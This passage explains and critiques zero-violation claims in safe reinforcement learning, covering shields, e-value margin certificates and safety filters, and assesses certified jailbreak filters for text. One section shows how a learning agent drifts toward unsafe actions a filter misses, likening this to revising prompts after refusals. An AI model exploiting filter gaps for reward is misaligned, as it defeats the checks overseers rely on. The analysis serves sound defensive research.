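Without such a simulator, an agent has to collect the data while it acts. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recalculated the shield every 1,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. Cautious estimates didn't always produce safer behaviour. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. The shield then kept it on that route because less explored, possibly safer routes still looked risky.

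The number of steps that the probability covers also mattered. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield's look-ahead was 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of episodes under the final policy ended in a violation, compared with 0.0% when it was 100 steps.

### Certifying a safety margin during operation

A robust barrier function needs a margin for errors in the model, and a margin that is always large enough may slow the robot down. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) starts with a cautious margin and searches for a smaller one while the robot operates.

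For each smaller margin, a program keeps an evidence score, or e-value, that starts at 1. In one example, a margin is too small if the model's error exceeds it in at least 10% of steps. The program multiplies the score by 1.05 after each step within the margin and by 0.55 after each step beyond it. If the margin is too small, the average multiplier is at most

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the program checks. After 62 steps in a row within the margin, the score passes 20 and the program certifies the margin. If one step exceeds the margin, the program needs 74 steps within it instead of 62.

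An ordinary test would need only 29 clean steps to rule out a rate of 10%. A multiplier of 1.11 would also reach 20 after 29 clean steps, but the matching multiplier for an error is zero, so the test could never reach 20 after a single error. A smaller multiplier requires more clean steps but lets the test recover from errors.

The method doesn't require independent steps or constant conditions, but a certificate shows only that the risk was below the limit at some point before the program issued it. To use the smaller margin afterwards, the developer must know how fast the risk can rise as the robot's state, its commands and the disturbances change. The developer also needs a fallback margin that is certain to be large enough. If the developer is wrong about either, the guarantee no longer applies.

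Trakas and colleagues simulated a robot in a maze, with 200 runs per method and a 30% limit on the risk that the model's error exceeds the margin at the next step. The certified controllers never exceeded this limit, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the share of runs in which they would. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded it at least once in 99.5% of runs. This is consistent with that method's guarantee, which covers only the average over time.

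A 30% risk per step is a weak basis for a claim about a whole run. In one setting, the guarantee itself was allowed a 20% chance of failing. The paper's formula for the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100% there within five steps of the earliest possible certificate.

Smaller margins also saved only a modest amount of time. With the cautious margin, the robot finished in 54.4 seconds on average and never broke the barrier condition, which limits how fast it may approach the edge of the safe set. In the same setting, the certified controller with the smallest margins finished in 51.3 seconds and broke the condition in 7.4% of steps. Breaking the condition doesn't necessarily cause a collision, but a developer who wants to claim zero violations would do better to keep the cautious margin.

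### Certificates for text filters

Some methods for text filters prove that an attacker can't change the filter's decision with a limited number of edits. One of them, erase-and-check, was introduced by Aounon Kumar and colleagues in 2023. It addresses attacks that add a string of meaningless tokens to a harmful prompt to make the filter misclassify it.

To protect against up to 20 tokens added to the end of a prompt, the filter checks the full prompt and the 20 shorter versions made by removing between 1 and 20 tokens from the end. It blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of these 21 versions. If an attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original harmful prompt, so the attack can't succeed if the classifier flags the original.

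If the classifier misses 5% of harmful prompts in their plain form, the certificate doesn't cover those 5%. It also doesn't cover a suffix of 21 tokens or a prompt that the attacker has reworded.

The extra checks can raise the false-alarm rate, because part of a harmless prompt may look harmful. "How do I kill a frozen program?" becomes "How do I kill" after a few deletions. If each of the 21 checks had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would block 2.1% of harmless prompts. Protecting against tokens inserted anywhere requires many more checks. For a 50-token prompt with up to three insertions, the filter may have to check 20,876 versions.

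Randomized smoothing takes a vote instead. It became well known through work on images by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter in 2019, and versions for text hide or delete words at random. Suppose a filter makes many copies of a 100-word prompt, each showing only ten randomly chosen words, and follows the majority of the classifier's verdicts. If an attacker replaces three words, the chance that a copy shows none of them is

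(90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) = 72.7%

The attacker can therefore affect at most 27.3% of the votes. If more than 77.3% of all possible copies would get the verdict "harmful", replacing any three words cannot overturn the majority.

The filter can't check every possible copy, so it estimates this share from a random sample. If it labels 850 of 1,000 random copies "harmful", the 95% lower bound on the share is about 83%, which is enough for the certificate to hold with 95% confidence for that prompt.

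The same calculation can also certify a wrong verdict. If the filter labels 850 of 1,000 copies of a harmful prompt "harmless", it lets the prompt through, and the certificate proves that changing three words would not have made the filter block it. A developer who advertises certified decisions therefore still has to report the miss rate on unaltered harmful prompts.

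## When reward and benchmark results depend on the filter

Some papers use a zero-violation result to support a further claim, that the safety filter does not reduce the system's performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes both claims about reinforcement learning. It proves that an agent can train behind a suitable filter without ever failing and still earn as much reward in the long run as the best safe agent. It also reports simulated driving tests with zero violations and rewards at or above those of other methods.

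The claim about safety and the claim about reward need different things from the filter, so a reader has to check them separately.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem is about systems that must avoid certain failure states with certainty. An action counts as safe if every possible result leaves the system in a state from which it can go on avoiding failure for ever. A "perfect" filter meets two conditions:

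- It is valid: whatever the agent proposes, the filter passes on a safe action.
- It is least restrictive: if the proposed action is already safe, the filter doesn't change it.

Safety requires only a valid filter and a safe starting state, for the same reason as with the drone's shield at the junction. With both, the agent is safe from the first step of training, when it still acts almost at random.

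Equal reward also requires the filter to be least restrictive. A perfect filter lets through exactly the safe actions, so an agent choosing among all actions behind the filter has the same real options as one choosing among the safe actions without it:

max over all a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × E[V(s′)]} = max over safe a of {r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]}

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, φ(s, a) is the action the filter passes on, and V(s′) is the best total reward possible from the next state s′. E averages over possible next states, and γ discounts later rewards. Because the two sides are equal in every safe state, the best filtered agent and the best safe agent earn the same total reward.

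Suppose a delivery robot can wait (0 points), take a detour (6 points) or cross a road (10 points), and only crossing the road is unsafe.

| Filter | Actions it lets through | Best reward | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Wait, detour | 6 | Yes |
| Valid but too cautious | Wait | 0 | Yes |
| Leaky | Wait, detour, road | 10 | No |

The leaky filter gives the highest reward, so a filtered agent earning at least as much as an unfiltered one is not evidence that the filter is valid.

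The theorem also requires the same filter to stay in place after training. If the perfect filter replaces "road" with "detour", a robot that always proposes the road earns 6 points, the best possible score, and has no reason to learn anything else. Without the filter, the same robot drives across the road.

Finally, the learning method must be one that would converge without a filter, and neither the filter nor the environment may change over time. The convergence proofs that Oh and colleagues cite cover simpler versions of these methods than the neural-network versions in their experiments. The theorem doesn't establish how long learning takes.

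### The driving tests

Both tests use a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car earns reward for getting closer to a fixed goal and a bonus for reaching it. It must not hit any of four pillars or cross the wall around the area. In the Circle task, the car earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must not cross the wall. The pillars and walls stay in the same places throughout, so the results cover one layout per task with varying starting positions.

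Both filters use a fallback controller, trained beforehand to keep the car away from obstacles. The value filter uses a neural network to score how safe the situation is and switches to the fallback if the score is too low. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It accepts the action if the simulated car comes to a stop, and otherwise applies the fallback.

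Oh and colleagues compared the filtered agents with two methods that have no filter. The first is standard soft actor-critic (SAC), which the filtered agents also used to learn. Its only safety measure is ending the episode after a violation. The second, constrained policy optimization (CPO), tries to keep the average cost of violations within a limit. They trained each method five times per task, with a different random seed each time.

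| Method | Violations in Goal | Reward in Goal | Violations in Circle | Reward in Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout filter | 0 | About equal to SAC | 0 | Highest |
| Value filter | Some | About equal to SAC | Some | About equal to SAC |
| SAC | Second most | – | Most | – |
| CPO | Most | Much lower | Second most | Very low |

CPO learned more slowly than the other methods. When Oh and colleagues let it train until its reward levelled off, it caught up with the others in Goal and with SAC in Circle. CPO may also have been at a disadvantage because its networks had 64 units per layer and the other methods' networks had 256, although the main text says all methods had the same capacity.

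Five runs per method is a small sample for claiming equal reward. With that many runs, a standard two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in reward only if the difference is at least about twice the standard deviation between runs. Oh and colleagues report very little variation between runs for SAC and the filtered agents, so a large undetected loss of reward is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

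The theorem doesn't explain these rewards, because neither filter is known to be perfect. The value filter isn't valid, since it allowed violations. The rollout filter may be valid but is probably not least restrictive. It rejects an action if its own fallback can't stop the car within 100 steps, even if a better driver could have avoided every obstacle. The rewards are experimental evidence that the filters were permissive enough for these two tasks.

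The rewards also don't show that the filtered agents had found the best safe behaviour. In Circle, unfiltered SAC's reward levelled off below the reward of the agent with the rollout filter, even though an unfiltered car can drive any route that a filtered one can. Reward can therefore level off well before an agent has found the best behaviour.

Unsafe driving also earns little extra reward in these tasks. The circle lies inside the wall, and the shortest path to the goal often avoids the pillars. A filter may reduce reward more in tasks where the fastest route is dangerous.

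### What the zero shows

The upper bound on the violation rate depends on what counts as a trial. Goal had five runs of 100,000 steps and Circle had five runs of 150,000. Oh and colleagues don't give the episode length, so the middle row assumes 1,000 steps, as in the Safety Gymnasium test by Huriot and colleagues.

| Unit | Trials in Goal | Upper bound in Goal | Trials in Circle | Upper bound in Circle |
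|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 500,000 | 6 in a million | 750,000 | 4 in a million |
| Episode of 1,000 steps | 500 | 0.6% | 750 | 0.4% |
| Training run | 5 | 45% | 5 | 45% |

If steps are independent, a rate of six violations per million steps gives a 45% chance of at least one violation in a run of 100,000 steps. For runs of that length, "fewer than six violations per million steps" is therefore equivalent to "violations in fewer than 45% of training runs", although the first sounds far stronger.

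Steps in a training run are not independent, because the agent keeps changing and each step starts where the last one ended. An agent that discovers a weakness in the filter may use it thousands of times, while an agent in another run never finds it. The training run is therefore the safest unit to count for a claim about training new agents. Even counting runs may overstate the evidence if all five runs in a task used the same trained fallback controller, since they would give little evidence of how often training produces a good one. Oh and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could count the episodes and add more runs.

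The comparison methods serve as a positive control, because they did violate the rules in both tasks.

The reported zero also excludes violations during the training of the filter's fallback controller, which came before the driving agent's training. The fallback trained for two million simulated steps, 20 times as many as one Goal run. Excluding this stage makes no difference if the fallback learns in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, but anyone training the whole system on a real car would have to count those crashes too.

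The same omission affects the claim that the rollout filter made learning faster in Circle. Oh and colleagues measured speed in the driving agent's steps, each of which can require up to 100 simulated steps. A run of 150,000 steps can therefore require up to 15 million simulated steps, in addition to the two million for the fallback.

### The argument behind the zero

The stronger support for the zero is an argument about the rollout filter:

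1. At the start, the fallback can bring the car to a stop without hitting anything.
2. The filter accepts a new action only if the simulation shows that the fallback could still stop the car safely afterwards.
3. If the filter rejects an action, the fallback carries on with the stop that the filter checked one step earlier.
4. Once the car has stopped, it stays where it is.

The car therefore always has a checked way to stop. This holds even with a poor fallback, which only makes the filter reject more actions. But the argument depends on several premises.

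The simulator can match the car exactly in these tests because the car exists only in simulation. A simulation of a real car can be wrong, as in the wet-road example, and would have to start from the car's exact position and speed. The driving agent in the experiments receives 40 or 72 sensor readings, which describe nearby obstacles but may not be enough to restart a simulation exactly.

The theorem requires an action to be safe for every possible result, so a single simulation is enough only if the action has just one possible result. If a wheel sometimes slips, the filter would have to simulate the slip as well.

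The filter treats a stopped car as safe, which is correct among fixed pillars and walls but not if other objects can move or the car stops on a railway crossing. It also counts any speed below 0.01 as stopped, so the car must not roll into anything from that speed.

The filter accepts an action only if the fallback can then stop the car within a horizon of 100 steps. If stopping would take 101 steps, the filter rejects the action and the car stays safe. A short horizon therefore lowers the reward but doesn't cause violations, provided that the car starts with a checked way to stop.

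None of these premises supports the value filter. Oh and colleagues call it "error-prone" and acknowledge it has no formal guarantee. They also tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest reward and fewest violations, 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle. The published results therefore come from thresholds tuned on the same tasks, and a new experiment could well show more violations.

### How a learning agent finds the gaps

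A filter's miss rate on random actions, measured before training, can be far lower than its miss rate during training, because a learning agent repeats whatever earns the most reward. If the filter misses an unsafe action that earns more than the safe ones, training makes that action more common.

Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible actions, of which 800 are safe and earn 10 points each. The other 200 are unsafe shortcuts worth 15 points each. The filter blocks 198 of them and makes the robot brake instead, which earns 0 points. If the robot picks actions at random, the filter misses 1% of the unsafe ones (2 in 200).

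Suppose each training update doubles the weight of the two missed shortcuts relative to the safe actions and halves the weight of the blocked ones.

| Updates | Share of unsafe proposals that the filter misses | Violations per action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 39% | 1.9% | 9.8 |
| 5 | 91% | 7.4% | 10.3 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 72% | 13.6 |

The filter is the same in every row. Its miss rate rises because the agent stops proposing the shortcuts the filter blocks and keeps proposing the ones it misses. The agent doesn't need a model of the filter for this to happen. Training has much the same effect as revising a prompt after each refusal, but an agent may make hundreds of thousands of attempts.

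The reward also becomes misleading. With a perfect filter, no agent in this example could average more than 10 points, so every point above 10 comes from violations. If the judge misses the same violations as the filter, the developer will see zero violations and an unusually good score.

The experiments by Oh and colleagues provide only weak evidence on this effect. The value filter let violations through during training, which Oh and colleagues attribute to errors in its neural network. But they don't report its miss rate on random actions, so we can't tell whether training raised it. The rewards show no sign of exploitation, since the agent with the value filter earned about as much as the one with the rollout filter in Goal and less in Circle. The effect would be hard to see in these tasks because unsafe driving adds little reward and a violation ends the episode.

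The developer could test the filter directly by recording the actions the agent proposes at several stages of training, having an independent judge label them, and calculating the miss rate at each stage. The developer could also train a second agent with a filter known to be valid. If the first agent earns more reward, either its filter lets unsafe actions through or the valid filter blocks too many safe ones, and the labelled actions would show which.

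### What "safe" and "reward" mean in a benchmark

Results from Safety Gymnasium are hard to compare because researchers use different rules for violations. They usually model the benchmark's tasks as constrained Markov decision processes, where each violation has a cost and the agent maximizes its reward while keeping the average total cost per episode within a budget. Oh and colleagues point out that such an agent can meet its budget and still have rare catastrophic failures.

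Other methods end the episode at the first violation, as in the SAC runs, or subtract a penalty from the reward. Lagrangian methods adjust the size of the penalty during training. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) notes that these methods can balance cost and reward well with enough tuning, but can't guarantee safety at any particular time.

Suppose a car can earn 10 points per step by driving carefully or 15 by driving fast, and fast driving causes a crash once in 1,000 steps. An episode lasts 100 steps. The table shows which choice earns the most points under each rule.

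| Rule | Best choice | Reward per episode | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 crashes per episode on average | Fast | 1,500 | 9.5% |
| A crash ends the episode | Fast | 1,428 | 9.5% |
| A crash costs 1,000 points | Fast | 1,400 | 9.5% |
| A valid filter | Careful | 1,000 | 0% |

Under the first rule, the fast car counts as safe because it has exactly 0.1 crashes per episode on average. The 1,000-point penalty takes away only one point per step on average, while driving fast gains five, so the penalty would have to exceed 5,000 points for careful driving to earn more reward. Papers also differ in whether they report the reward before or after the penalty. For the fast car, the reward is 1,500 before the penalty and 1,400 after it.

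The valid filter has the lowest reward, but it is the only one in the table that meets a zero-violation specification. The theorem by Oh and colleagues is consistent with this, because it compares a filtered agent with the best *safe* agent and doesn't guarantee that the filtered agent will match one that is allowed to crash.

CPO's violations also need careful interpretation. The method is allowed to violate constraints up to a set budget, so violations within that budget show that it is unsuitable for a system that must never fail, but not that it learned badly.

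Ending an episode when the robot crashes can encourage crashes. If the robot loses one point per step and needs 50 steps to reach a goal worth 20 points, driving there earns −30, while crashing on the first step earns about −1.

Ending an episode at the first violation also changes the violation count, because each episode can then contain only one. An agent that always crashes after 50 steps will have 2,000 violations in 100,000 steps, while one that always crashes after 1,000 steps will have 100, although both crash in every episode. In the Safety Gymnasium test by Huriot and colleagues, episodes continued after a violation, so their counts can't be compared with those of Oh and colleagues, even though both used the same benchmark.

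Early endings also affect the average reward, because an agent that crashes can't earn anything for the rest of the episode. In Circle, this probably lowered SAC's reward early in training. It explains less of the gap in final reward, since SAC had few new violations by the end of training.

### Zero violations while the filter grows

Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, also claim zero violations during training, but their filter becomes less restrictive as the agent learns. It starts with a few small regions of states in which simple backup controllers are known to keep the system safe forever. It then adds every state from which a backup controller can return to one of these regions in a fixed time without a violation.

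A neural network learns to act as an additional backup controller. It may be useless at first, but the filter counts a state as safe only if the predicted path from it returns to a known safe set in time. The network therefore adds no safe states until it can produce such paths, and it adds more as it improves.

Their theorem assumes that engineers know the system's equations exactly, that the original backup controllers work, and that the system starts in the safe set. Because a computer checks the predicted path only at intervals, the filter also needs a safety margin of at least

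½ × time between checks × highest speed of the state × steepest change in the safety function

If checks are 0.1 seconds apart, the highest speed is 2 units per second and the steepest change is 1 per unit, the margin is 0.1. The filter must also correct its commands often enough. Rabiee and Safari state that the guarantee still holds if the interval is short enough and the margin is suitable.

The method was tested on one simulated pendulum with a limited motor. The pendulum had to stay within about 151 degrees of upright and turn no faster than about two radians per second. The reward was highest at about 46 degrees, outside the original safe set.

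Without a filter, the agent violated the limits several times. With only the two original backup controllers, it had no violations but couldn't reach the best position. With the additional learned controller, it again had no violations and earned more reward. The two filtered agents show that a valid filter can still lower the reward if it isn't permissive enough.

The results section doesn't give the number of training runs, so a reader can't calculate an upper bound on the violation rate per run. The zero-violation result depends mainly on the proof, and the simulation follows the same equations the proof assumes. The convergence result by Oh and colleagues doesn't cover this method, because it requires a filter that stays the same throughout training.

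### Zero violations of a limit above zero

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) says that its agent trains with "no constraint violations". The constraint is that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state must stay below a chosen limit, so an agent can reach unsafe states without violating it.

The limit was between 0.1% and 5% in their tests. The table shows how many unsafe episodes each limit would allow on average over one training run if every episode ran to full length. Each limit would allow more if episodes were shorter.

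| Task | Limit per episode | Full-length episodes in training | Unsafe episodes allowed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.1% | 625 | 0.6 |
| Colour bomb, first version | 5% | 250 | 12.5 |
| Colour bomb, second version | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Bridge crossing, each version | 1% | 333 | 3.3 |
| Pacman | 1% | 500 | 5 |

In the colour bomb tasks, the agent moves around a grid and must avoid bombs. Reaching a bomb in 20 of 400 training episodes would be compatible with the guarantee.

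The shield gives the agent a risk allowance. Suppose the agent has 5% left, and its next action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. It can divide the risk between them in any way that averages no more than 5%, such as 5% for each, or 10% for A and 0% for B. It must also give each state at least the lowest risk achievable from there. If even the best behaviour from A fails 8% of the time, A needs at least 8%, which leaves at most 2% for B.

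A program calculates these lowest risks before training. The usual method, value iteration, approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early would make the shield too permissive. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a version that gives an upper bound instead.

Shielding methods assume that the part of the environment that affects safety is known. If engineers have to learn it by experiment, violations can occur before the shield exists. The paper says that its method has "exactly zero" violations if a sufficiently safe way of exploring is available from the start, but it counts only violations of the probability limit.

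The shielded agent stayed within its limits and earned the maximum reward, or nearly, in both colour bomb tasks and both bridge tasks. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially in the bridge tasks, where the unshielded agent crossed dangerous ground to go straight to the reward. Agents trained with CPO or a Lagrangian method learned to stay within the limits but didn't earn good rewards in every task.

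That comparison depends partly on how strict the limits were, so a ranking of methods at one limit may not hold at another. In further experiments with a limit of 50%, CPO came close to the best policy in the first colour bomb task and in media streaming, although it took much longer.

PROSH, a later method, works without a known model of the environment, but its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average cost, and the limit depends on how accurately a neural network has learned to predict costs. In a small example from the paper, the budget is 0.5 and the best policy takes a costly action half of the time. A filter that blocked every costly action would rule out that policy, even though the policy stays within the budget.
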